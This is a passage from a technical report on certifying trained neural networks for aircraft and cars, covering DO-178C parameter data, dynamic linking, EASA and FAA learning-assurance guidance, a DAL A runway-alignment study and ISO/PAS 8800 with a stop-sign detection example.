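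Developers can also avoid the interpreter by using a code generator, which translates the network into code that performs only that network's operations. Zephyr Project's *Fast development of AI applications in Zephyr with Linkable Loadable Extensions* (2024) illustrates the drawback of each approach on small devices. microTVM compiles each model into a tailored library, so changing the model means rebuilding the code. LiteRT for Microcontrollers interprets a model file, but needs a rebuild when a new model uses an operator that the installed engine lacks. Tailored code therefore contains less unused code, but model changes require rebuilding it more often.

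### Do weights count as data?

DO-178C has a category that looks made for a separate weights file. A parameter data item is a set of data that influences how software behaves without changing the executable code, and that the developer manages as a separate configuration item. FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists the concept among the additions to the 2011 edition of the standard. Developers may verify such data separately from the code if four conditions hold:

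- tests show that the code correctly handles data files with the defined structure and attributes, such as permitted ranges;
- the code is robust with respect to that structure and those attributes;
- the developer can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents;
- the project's records allow separate management of the data.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network at Airbus Helicopters that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, each recorded at 25 moments. The team assumed DAL C. They classified the network's weights as parameter data so that they could retrain it without changing the documents and evidence for the code.

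The first condition is easy to meet, because testers can run the same loops with various sets of weights and compare the results with independent calculations. Robustness took more design work. For a node with inputs *x* between 0 and 1, weights *w* and bias *b*, the largest possible sum has a simple limit:

$$\left|\sum_j w_j x_j + b\right| \le \sum_j |w_j| + |b| = \lVert w \rVert_1 + |b|.$$

If every permitted weights file keeps the right-hand side within the range of the computer's number format, no file can cause an overflow at that node. The helicopter network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which feeds its result from one moment into the calculation for the next. ReLU has no upper limit, so values could grow from step to step. Valot and colleagues replaced it with a clamp, which limits values to between 0 and 1. The network's internal memory then gains at most 1 per step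 and cannot exceed 25 after 25 steps. Interval bound propagation, a formal method that calculates the range of values each layer can produce, confirmed that the intermediate results fit the chosen number formats.

The team also required the norm of each weight matrix to stay below its value before training. They observe that weights usually move around their starting values during training and that common techniques tend to shrink them, but future retraining isn't guaranteed to behave this way. A file that exceeded the limit would fail the check, and the developers would have to train again or redo the robustness analysis. This is reasonable because the problem would show up before installation.

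Network weights fit the third condition badly. The cruise adviser at least has the slower algorithm as a reference, but the helicopter network takes 350 input numbers, and no formula gives the helicopter's correct weight for each combination. The network's main accuracy requirement is an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and the trained model achieved 1.9% on the test data. This is useful evidence about average behaviour on those data, but it falls well short of verifying all the behaviour that the network weights produce. An authority would have to accept statistical evidence instead of full verification.

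The objectives for the data file itself raise the same problem. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains in *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022) that the first of these objectives applies even at Level D. The file must contain exactly the elements that the requirements define, and each element must have "the correct value", agree with the others and comply with its attributes.

An engineer can measure the correct value of each entry in a table of sensor corrections, but no requirement gives a correct value for an individual weight in the adviser's network. A developer could define correct weights as those identical to the output of training and verify them with a checksum, as Valot and colleagues do. This would catch a copying error but not a badly trained network. Alternatively, the developer could treat the whole file as correct if the model meets its requirements, but all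 the evidence for that would have to come from testing the model.

The second objective applies at levels A to C and requires verification to cover every element of the file. The forum compares it to structural coverage and suggests, as one option, tracing each element to a test. For a network, such tracing shows as little as code coverage does. In the previous section, the single test of the two-node layer used all four weights and both biases, yet it still passed when one weight was wrong.

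Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, consider the trained parameters at least as important as the code that processes them. If so, a developer should not expect the parameter-data rules to reduce the evidence needed for the model. The rules do offer a way to keep the evidence for the code when the weights change.

Some parameter data can change after certification without a new approval of every file. *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020) describes a Level A engine controller whose pressure sensor needs its own correction map. There could be hundreds or thousands of maps, so the approval covers the map's size and value ranges, and the factory fills in and checks the values for each unit. The software plans must describe how the factory will meet both objectives, so the authority reviews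 that process too.

The forum's examples of data installed under an approved process, rather than as an approved file, are all calibration or configuration data, whose values someone can check individually against a measurement or an equipment list. Retraining can change the function itself, so the adviser's weights look more like the forum's other case, a file completed before certification. Changing the contents of such a file calls for a change impact analysis, new verification and recertification. A manufacturer might still hope to install retrained weights under an approved process, and medical regulators have a comparable idea in pre-authorised model updates.

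An airline also cannot treat the weights as user-modifiable data. According to the forum, data counts as user-modifiable only if changing it has no adverse effect on safety, operational capabilities or crew workload, among other things. If a tool fills in the file and nobody verifies the result against the two objectives, the developer has to qualify the tool under the criterion for tools that could insert an error into airborne software. Few developers would want to do that for a training framework, so in practice they have to verify the file.

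Valot and colleagues rejected common model files such as ONNX and LiteRT for the target computer, because conversion adds complexity and the formats are unsuited to decades of support. They store the weights as plain arrays whose dimensions appear in an interface document, and a checksum test at power-on checks that the weights are intact. Their design falls between the first two arrangements. The project manages the weights separately, but the linker connects the code to the arrays when it builds the executable, so retraining still produces a new executable file. An assessor could reasonably ask whether the weights meet the definition of a parameter data item, even if every processor instruction stays the same.

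### A loader developed to Level A

The case that dynamic linking is possible at the highest assurance level, DO-178C Level A, rests on Deos, a real-time operating system for avionics from the US company DDC-I. According to DDC-I's *Minimizing Change Impact* (2020), developers compile and link each application and library into a separate file with its own digital signature. At start-up, the Deos kernel loads these files into protected memory and links them there, without altering their signatures. DDC-I developed the loader to Level A.

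A loader that connects a call to the wrong address can make an application fail however thoroughly the application was tested. The loader therefore needs the same level of assurance as the most critical program that relies on it. Ordinary desktop loaders lack the evidence to support that level of assurance.

Several Deos applications can share one read-only copy of a library's code while each keeps its own data. Replacing the library doesn't change the application files, but it can still affect how the applications run. DDC-I's *How to Certify Your Code Once* gives the example of a new library version that uses more data and stack space, causing an application to exceed its memory quota or overflow its stack. The integrator can raise both limits in a configuration file. An unchanged signature is therefore good evidence that an application's file is the same, but not that the application will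 still work.

Deos shows that a developer can use dynamic linking and complete the DO-178C process. A general inference engine running on Deos would still need its own evidence, at the level required for the function it supports.

### Static by default in a car platform

Developers have stronger reasons to share code between applications on car computers. Eclipse S-CORE provides middleware, a layer of common services for the applications on a vehicle computer, and expects 5 to 20 or more applications to use it on some computers. Its record of 15 May 2026 recommends static libraries with shared versions of selected modules, after comparing that policy with static libraries only, shared libraries only, and both for every module.

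The safety argument for static linking is that the car runs the same program that was tested, and nobody can substitute a library afterwards. Static linking also makes failures easier to investigate, because engineers need only the one executable to interpret a memory dump after a crash. With shared libraries, they need the exact version of each library loaded at the time.

Shared libraries can also have safety advantages. Under ISO 26262 the unit under test must correspond to the deployed item, and Eclipse S-CORE argues that a shared library can be that item. One team could qualify the library and several products could reuse it, provided its configuration stays the same. A shared library can also hide its internal functions so that applications cannot call them by mistake. When someone finds a fault, the manufacturer can replace one file, possibly over the air, instead of rebuilding and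 retesting every application. A slow repair is a safety problem because vehicles keep running the faulty version until it is replaced.

Much of the risk that people attribute to dynamic linking comes from pre-compiled libraries. If the integrator builds the shared libraries and the applications together from source code, the compiler catches an incompatible interface just as it would with static linking. It cannot do so for a library that arrives already compiled. The remaining risk is that replacing one library in the field can create a combination that nobody has tested.

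Under the proposal, a module could have a shared version if it is large and widely used, needs independent updates, crosses between programming languages, depends on certain open-source licences or supports plug-ins. Eclipse S-CORE recommends the static version for an integrator with a single application or a hard real-time controller, which would include the cruise adviser. An inference engine used by ten programs on one vehicle computer would be a plausible candidate for sharing.

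The project has not adopted this policy. The record is still marked "proposed", whereas Eclipse S-CORE's *DR-001-Proc*, on feature delivery, is marked "accepted". Eclipse S-CORE's *AI Platform*, a draft request for AI support up to ASIL B, is stricter about the inference engine. It has developers select the engine at compile time and rejects selection at run time, to keep behaviour deterministic and simplify certification. Accelerator libraries from chip makers would sit behind a thin common interface.

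### Loading code after start-up

If libraries are linked once, before the application begins work, engineers have a fixed program to examine. A program can also load more code later, on Linux-like systems by calling `dlopen`. Sourceware advises developers who want robust applications not to use this function, because loading and unloading code during operation greatly complicates managing symbols and each thread's private memory. Without `dlopen`, and with a suitable memory setting, the library does not need to allocate this memory after a thread has started. The advice is about reliability, and Sourceware warns in its manual that following it does not protect against malicious libraries.

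Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices, has loadable extensions that let a running application receive a new model together with new operators or a new engine. In a demonstration on a simulated microcontroller board, the Zephyr Project sends the device an extension containing a model and the LiteRT engine over a serial link. It then replaces the engine with microTVM without stopping the device or reinstalling the main application.

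This saves developers a lot of time when they compare models, and the project also suggests it for updating devices in production. The demonstration was not meant as a safety argument. For a safety function, engineers would have to show that a new module fits in the memory free at that moment, that no task is still using the old one, and that an interrupted transfer leaves the device in a known state. One option is to use loadable modules in the laboratory and deliver the chosen model in a fixed executable.

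### New weights, same architecture

If Collins retrains the adviser on revised fuel-burn figures but keeps the same layers, the network still has 5,451 weights and biases, which take up 21,804 bytes as 32-bit numbers. However the network is linked or loaded, engineers have to compare the new version with the slower algorithm across the intended flight conditions, because the old accuracy results no longer apply. They also have to check again that it never recommends a level above the certified ceiling.

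If the weights are linked into the same executable as the code, retraining produces a new file and a new part number. The code may change too, because a compiler with access to the weights may use them to optimise it, for example by dropping a multiplication by zero. Developers can prevent this by keeping the weights in a separate source file and turning off optimisation across files. They can then compare the old and new executables. If they can show that only the weights and the identifying data differ, most of the evidence on the inference code should remain valid. If they can't, the change impact analysis has to cover the code as well.

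If the weights are in a separate file, changing them leaves the executable bit-for-bit identical. The developer checks the new file's structure, ranges and checksum, records which version of the program it belongs to, and runs the accuracy tests with the approved executable on the target computer. The old timing evidence probably still holds. For example, the helicopter network of Valot and colleagues has fixed loop counts and balanced branches, so nothing in its software should make the running time depend on the weights.

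The work is similar for a shared engine that reads a model file, except that the engine may have changed since the first approval. If half the fleet runs engine version 2.0 and the other half runs 2.1, the developer has to test the new weights with both versions or restrict the weights to one. If the model is compiled into the shared library, changing the weights requires a new library, and the developer also has to recheck its interface and memory use.

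A module that the adviser loads during operation contains code, so the developer has to show that only the weights in it have changed or else verify it as new software. The developer must also test that the exchange doesn't make the adviser miss its 50-millisecond deadline, that the pilot never sees advice from a half-loaded network, and that the old module remains available if the new one fails its integrity check. Collins could avoid most of this work by allowing the exchange only on the ground with the adviser switched off, but then loading the module at run time would have no advantage over an ordinary restart.

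## What must be shown for a model in a civil aircraft?

No matter how the weights get into the aircraft, the aviation authority needs evidence that the network gives good answers. DO-178C doesn't specify what would count as evidence, and as of early December 2026, neither does any other published aviation standard. EASA has set out its expectations in some detail and is turning them into rules. The FAA agrees with each applicant on what evidence is needed, and an industry committee is drafting a standard meant to serve both authorities.

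In an early paper, reported by Aviation Today (2021), EASA proposed shifting the effort to the data and the learning process, an activity it called learning assurance. EASA saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will also perform well on new operational data. Under the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, an applicant must find and correct errors in the learning process until the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The model must also generalise, meaning that it works on unseen inputs, and be robust, meaning that it still works under small disturbances.

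### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the left arm going down from system requirements to code and the right arm going up through tests of larger and larger parts. For a trained model, EASA and the industry committee add a V for learning before the usual one for implementation, which makes a W. The middle peak represents a model that has passed its own verification but has run only on a development computer.

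**Requirements and operational design domain.** The hazard assessment is largely unchanged. Engineers then specify the machine learning component's function, required accuracy and operational design domain. For the cruise adviser, the domain might consist of ranges for mass, wind and temperature, plus the combinations of values that can't occur. This step produces a written description of the domain and a set of requirements that reviewers have checked for correctness and completeness.

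**Data.** Engineers collect and label examples, then divide them into sets for training, for tuning the model during development, and for the final test. EASA's objectives call for explicit requirements on data quality, such as completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and for checks of the data against them. The adviser's labels come from the slower algorithm, so a wrong setting in that algorithm would introduce the same kind of error into every example. The evidence is the quality requirements, the results of the checks and a record of where the data came from.

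**Training.** The developer must document the whole path from raw data to finished model so that an auditor can trace any version of the model to its data and training run. The developer must also identify the training hardware and software, but needs to qualify them only if it claims that the training process itself reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model.

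**Model verification.** Testers measure the model's performance on independent data, using metrics the developer chose to suit the function. EASA also wants "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are upper limits on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the data in hand. Applicants may find these bounds the hardest item to supply. EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the research.

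**Implementation.** Programmers turn the model into software under DO-178C, or hardware engineers turn it into circuitry under DO-254, the equivalent standard for airborne electronics. Both standards apply unchanged. Conversion can alter the model's answers, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits, so EASA requires applicants to document each transformation and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. This step produces the usual software or hardware evidence and a comparison of the trained and embedded models.

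**Integration.** Engineers test the component inside the complete system, on the platform that will fly. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that part of the comparison between the component and the trained model belongs at this stage, because tests of individual software or hardware items can't show whether the two agree. If the developer later changes the inference platform, an impact analysis is needed to determine which objectives must be met again.

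EASA also asks for explanations suited to their audience. Engineers and auditors need enough technical detail to find the cause of a bad output, while a pilot needs to know in time whether to trust a recommendation. The system must also record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigation.

None of this restores traceability inside the network. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of EASA's latest concept paper, reports that EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can show that an input lay within the declared conditions, but nobody can show which requirement produced the output. This is much weaker than traceability, since the adviser can be wrong even about an ordinary flight in ordinary weather.

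### A draft standard that stops at DAL C

The committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns is drafting the W-shaped process as an industry standard (EUROCAE ED-324, SAE ARP6983). According to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning (on examples with known answers) and don't adapt in service. It goes no higher than DAL C, or the corresponding levels for air traffic systems, so developers can't use it when the hazard assessment gives DAL A or B.

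Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, the aviation term for a machine learning component. A constituent may include more than one model, and it can take two forms:

- It can contain several items, an item being a separately developed piece of software or hardware. A camera function might combine a network on its own processor with a conventional program that prepares the images.
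- It can be part of one item. The cruise adviser's network and scaling code could sit inside a larger flight-management program in this way.

The boundary marks where conventional system development stops and the learning process begins, and where conventional development resumes. It also prevents a developer from verifying a network separately from the scaling code its accuracy depends on.

According to the slides, the DAL C limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee also could not agree on guidance for DAL A and B. The first issue does not cover information security or human factors. The committee plans a second issue to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

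The committee has not yet published ED-324. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened the draft to public comment until mid-September, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but the work list in EUROCAE's *WG-114* still shows a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting information and use cases is June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the objectives without worked examples.

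### EASA's concept papers and proposed rules

EASA developed its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. These levels describe how work is divided between people and the AI, and are separate from the DAL. The cruise adviser is a Level 1 application at DAL D.

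EASA states in Issue 02 that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but the agency can apply the objectives to a particular project through a certification review item, its counterpart to the FAA's issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's restriction of early projects to constituents that include no DAL A or B items and to models trained offline by supervised learning. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes develop two independent components to a lower assurance level than the function they jointly perform, but EASA doesn't allow a lower level for a neural network merely because it is one of several components in a larger system.

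Proposed Issue 03 came out on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 applications. According to mefby, it would also let a system drop one assurance level if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but not below a fixed floor and never for the most catastrophic failures. That would depart from the usual practice, in which the level depends only on the consequences of failure.

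The binding rules are further from completion. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a set of general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September.

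A second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to the existing regulations for each area of aviation, such as aircraft certification. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the date for this proposal, but Ryan's report in September said it was still to come. Aircraft manufacturers therefore have a fairly full draft of what a trustworthy AI system needs, but no adopted rule makes those requirements part of a certification project.

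In the meantime, EASA uses special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel features, and certification review items to handle applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025. There is no public confirmation that EASA has granted one. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists its concept papers, proposed rules and research, but no approved application.

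### The FAA's route and the cruise adviser

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap in 2024. The agency wants applicants to use existing certification methods except where these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the designers remain accountable. Where a project needs a new method, the FAA and the applicant agree on it in an issue paper.

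In the meetings, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to base requirements on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical requirements for a cruise adviser.

| Characteristic | What it means | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The adviser matches the slower algorithm in 99% of cases |
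| Behaviour | What the model outputs, inside and outside its operational design domain | It never recommends a level above the certified ceiling |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | On new flights, its advice costs on average less than 0.2% extra fuel |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The 0.2% limit holds with 95% confidence |
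| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A change of 1 °C moves the recommendation by at most one flight level |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | The data include every permitted combination of mass, wind and temperature bands |

The FAA defines any output inside the operational design domain as intended behaviour and any output outside it as unintended, which differs from what a DO-178C engineer might expect. A bad recommendation on a normal flight is therefore classed as error, not unintended behaviour, and the applicant has to control it through the requirements on precision and expected error.

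Collins took its Recommended Cruise Level function through this route. Because the function is only DAL D, the company and the FAA could work out what new evidence a network requires with little risk to flights.

Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The paper explained how the company had collected and selected the data and how it had trained the network, including the tools and settings. It also reported tests of whether the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA reviewed this material and agreed on a method of compliance, recorded in an approved issue paper (project number SP06883WI-Q). The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. Although the network was only one component of a larger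 program, the FAA did not reduce the assurance required of it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude, fairly for DAL D, that existing processes can accommodate a neural network if the applicant supplies enough data and analysis. However, an issue paper settles how an applicant will show compliance and doesn't approve the equipment. The account also gives no network size, error rate or number of test cases (a figure such as 5,451 parameters is only an illustration), so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was. The case was about as favourable as possible, because Level D omits the objectives that fit a network worst and the slower algorithm supplied a reference answer for every test.

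### An argument for a DAL A runway system

The FAA has also paid for research on a much harder case. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The GE Aerospace and GE Vernova engineers who wrote it had tried their method on a DAL D function and wanted to test it on one whose failure could be catastrophic. The study does not represent FAA policy.

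The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects images unlike the training data. The network uses the remaining images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the runway. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. A pilot can override the autopilot in one version of the design, but nobody can in the other.

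The engineers used an existing public model and dataset. The images come from a flight simulator and show the view from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B on one runway at Grant County International Airport. Preprocessing removes the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrinks the image to 128 by 256 greyscale pixels, divides it into 128 square boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box. The network's input is therefore only 128 numbers. It has layers of 16, 8 and 8 nodes followed by two outputs, with 2,290 weights and biases in total.

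The dataset's creators trained one model for each lighting condition and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. The table gives the test loss, which combines the squared errors of both outputs, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
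| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The combined model, which the study uses, does far better at night than the three daytime models, and better than the one trained only on night images. Its night loss is still four to six times its loss in the other conditions. If the loss is the sum of the two mean squared errors, in metres and degrees, then a night loss of 15.7 means the typical sideways error could be up to about 4 metres ($\sqrt{15.7} \approx 4.0$). An average also hides the errors on the worst images, which matter most for a catastrophic failure. The study sets no accuracy that the network must reach, and its main requirement is only that the network shall compute the angle.

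The study contributes a safety argument based on three overarching properties. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as an alternative means of compliance for software that does not fit existing standards well.

- *Intent* means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want. For a network this also covers the training data, which take the place of low-level requirements.
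- *Correctness* means that the implementation does what the definition says under foreseeable operating conditions. Engineers check the trained model and then the version on the target computer, both against data that the development team has not used.
- *Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because a network has no separate parts to match with requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore have engineers list every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then write a requirement for the component, or for something downstream of it, that deals with each one. If they have covered every failure, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

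The conclusion follows only if the list is complete, and Paul and colleagues concede that this is hard to prove for real-world systems. They identify two failure conditions for the network. The first is poor robustness to noise or distortion, so they require the training data to include all known variations of this kind. The second is an input unlike the training data. The filter should remove such an input, but the unit then produces no output.

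The remaining case is a wrong answer to an ordinary but new image. The perception unit has no other information with which to detect the mistake, so Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to report a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They offer this as a simple illustration, but if the units run the same network, poor light could lead all three to the same wrong answer, and the system would detect no disagreement.

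The argument also assumes that preprocessing is identical in development, qualification and flight. It relies on other engineers to verify the preprocessing under conventional standards, and to verify that the flight management system meets the requirements placed on it. The development and qualification data must be kept separate, and each set must represent the foreseeable conditions. Paul and colleagues leave open how to test whether data are representative, how to define an abnormal image for the filter, and how to give a network a failure probability like that of a sensor. Without a failure probability, it is difficult to see how an applicant could complete the safety assessment for a catastrophic failure. The study provides a usable outline of a DAL A argument, but most of the evidence is still missing.

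### Judging the process or the deployed model

Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that draft ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The six characteristics reflect the FAA's preference for evaluating the deployed model, since testers can measure most of them on the finished network.

A careful development process is only indirect evidence about the network deployed in the aircraft. Two developers could follow the same approved steps and still produce models of different quality, and only tests of the final models would show which was better.

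One reason to judge the process is that those tests can miss labelling errors. If the people labelling runway images place the centreline half a metre too far left, and the test images contain the same mistake, a network that has learned it will score perfectly. Testing against those labels would not reveal the error, but a review of how they were made could. EASA's 2026 paper for regulators makes the general point that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

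The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, recommends in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that AI be judged on its role in the whole system rather than on the model alone, and that it meet the same safety requirements as conventional technology with the same risk. This is a reasonable safety target, but it doesn't settle what evidence an authority should accept when a network can't meet DO-178C objectives in the usual form.

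The two authorities are closer than the dispute suggests. EASA wants performance results on independent data and prefers little reliance on training tools. The FAA's sixth characteristic, data completeness, can't be measured on the model alone. They still disagree about how much test results can make up for evidence about data and training, and vice versa. The answer probably depends on the function. Engineers can compare a cruise adviser with its reference algorithm at millions of points, after which the training records add fairly little. No such algorithm exists for runway images, so the safety argument depends much more on how people chose and labelled them.

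Applicants who want approval from both EASA and the FAA can't wait for the two authorities to agree. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise them to develop machine learning components in a modular way, so that they can meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter. For a component like the cruise adviser, that means keeping complete data and training records for EASA even if the FAA looks mainly at the finished network.

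## What must be shown for a model in a car?

The car industry has had a document on trained models, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024, while aviation is still waiting for its first standard on them. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers use it with the standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because a model can fail for quite different reasons.

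### One missed pedestrian, three causes

Suppose a car's emergency braking relies on a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians. One evening the network fails to detect a woman crossing the road under an umbrella, and the car doesn't brake.

| Possible cause | What went wrong | Where developers find the requirements | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory fault | A bit flipped in the car's memory and changed one of the network's weights | ISO 26262 | Error-correcting memory, repeated checksums over the weights |
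| Software bug | The code that prepares the image cut off the edge where she was walking | ISO 26262 | Reviews and requirements-based tests of the code |
| Gap in the training data | Hardly anyone in the training images carried an umbrella | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Analysis of the dataset, new images, retraining, limits on use |

A frozen network is deterministic, so investigators who have the recorded image can tell the causes apart. They first run the image through the trained model on a development computer. If the model misses her there too, the problem lies in what it learned. If it finds her, they try a second car computer with the same software. If that computer also misses her, this suggests a bug, but if it detects her, the first computer may have a hardware fault.

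ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the next edition, excludes from its scope "nominal performance", meaning how well a function works when nothing is broken. The gap in the training data involved no malfunction, because the chips and the code did exactly what their specifications required.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, a subject called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Engineers look for functional insufficiencies, such as a network's weakness with umbrellas, and for the triggering conditions that expose them, such as rain at dusk. They also sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The umbrella scenario is an unknown hazard until a test drive or an accident report reveals it, and retraining may then remove the hazard.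 Before release, the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining hazards, including the unknown ones, pose an acceptable risk.

ISO 21448 covers machine learning only in an annex, according to the list of standards in Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023). *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis from Gothenburg, notes that the standard also lacks a framework for the AI life cycle, for example for assuring data quality. ISO/PAS 8800 provides such a framework. Its stated scope includes insufficient outputs, systematic errors and hardware errors of AI elements, but it refers developers to ISO 26262 for ordinary hardware and software faults.

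### From missed stop signs to a number

BSI has published a worked example of the life cycle, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It follows a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car through one round of development.

The requirements start with the vehicle. Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the driving software needs before it acts. This gives three safety requirements for the network:

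- **SR1:** It detects stop signs on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, it doesn't report one. The stated probability of 99% per frame probably means that it must be right in more than 99% of such frames.
- **SR3:** It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 173 pictures. If the network misses a sign in nine scattered frames, the car still has plenty of time to react. But a network that detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also scores 95%. SR1 therefore supports the target for missed signs only if someone also counts the misses for each sign. SR2 is also less strict than it appears, because a 1% error rate would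 allow 18 false reports a minute. The software that tracks objects from frame to frame has to reject nearly all of them.

Developers next translate the safety requirements into something they can measure on a set of images. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP), which combines three things. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real. Recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. The third is how well the box that the network draws fits the sign:

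$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two boxes overlap}}{\text{area that they cover together}}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the true box is 40 pixels square and the network draws one of the same size 10 pixels to the left, the overlap is 1,200 pixels, the combined area is 2,000 and the IoU is 0.6. A report counts as correct only if its IoU reaches a chosen limit. When a developer lowers the confidence that the network needs before it reports a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

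$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all object classes, and sometimes over several IoU thresholds. The first machine learning requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

A network can meet MLR1 and still breach SR1. If it makes no false reports, finds 90% of the signs and never finds the rest, its average precision is 0.90, which meets MLR1. But it misses 10% of the signs in the test images, and SR1 allows only 5%, so it breaches SR1 unless enough of the missed signs are more than 80 metres away. Hawkins does require developers to justify the threshold against all three safety requirements. For SR3, it suggests checking that every box that fails the IoU limit is also more than 1.2 metres out. The safety argument needs the converse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out fails the IoU limit. Otherwise,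 a box that breaches SR3 could count as correct.

MLR2 extends the mAP requirement to four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations.

### The dataset has a life cycle of its own

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to plan how they gather, analyse, verify and maintain each dataset. They must look for insufficiencies in the data, find the root causes and work out whether these could violate a safety requirement. They must also trace every requirement on the data to an AI safety requirement. A reviewer can then follow a requirement about fog, for example, to the foggy images, which restores some of the traceability that a network lacks.

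The example has five data requirements. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera (DR1) and show signs found on UK roads (DR2). The box around each sign must contain the entire sign, even if something partly hides it (DR3). All types of sign must appear equally often (DR4), and the images must cover every viable combination of conditions (DR5).

The data are about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, taken on German roads with a different camera. The developers accept the camera because it has the same resolution and comparable performance. They remove signs that don't occur in Britain, but this doesn't add the British signs that German roads lack. To balance the classes, they merge several rare wildlife warnings and discard surplus speed-limit signs.

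DR5 is the hardest to meet. The dataset averages about 1,200 images per type of sign, and the developers reserve a fifth of them for internal testing. That is too few to cover each of the 1,728 combinations even once, though some combinations can't occur in practice. The developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. They inspect a random sample of the generated images for accuracy. The safety case now depends partly on whether synthetic rain affects the network as real rain does, which a person can't determine by looking at samples.

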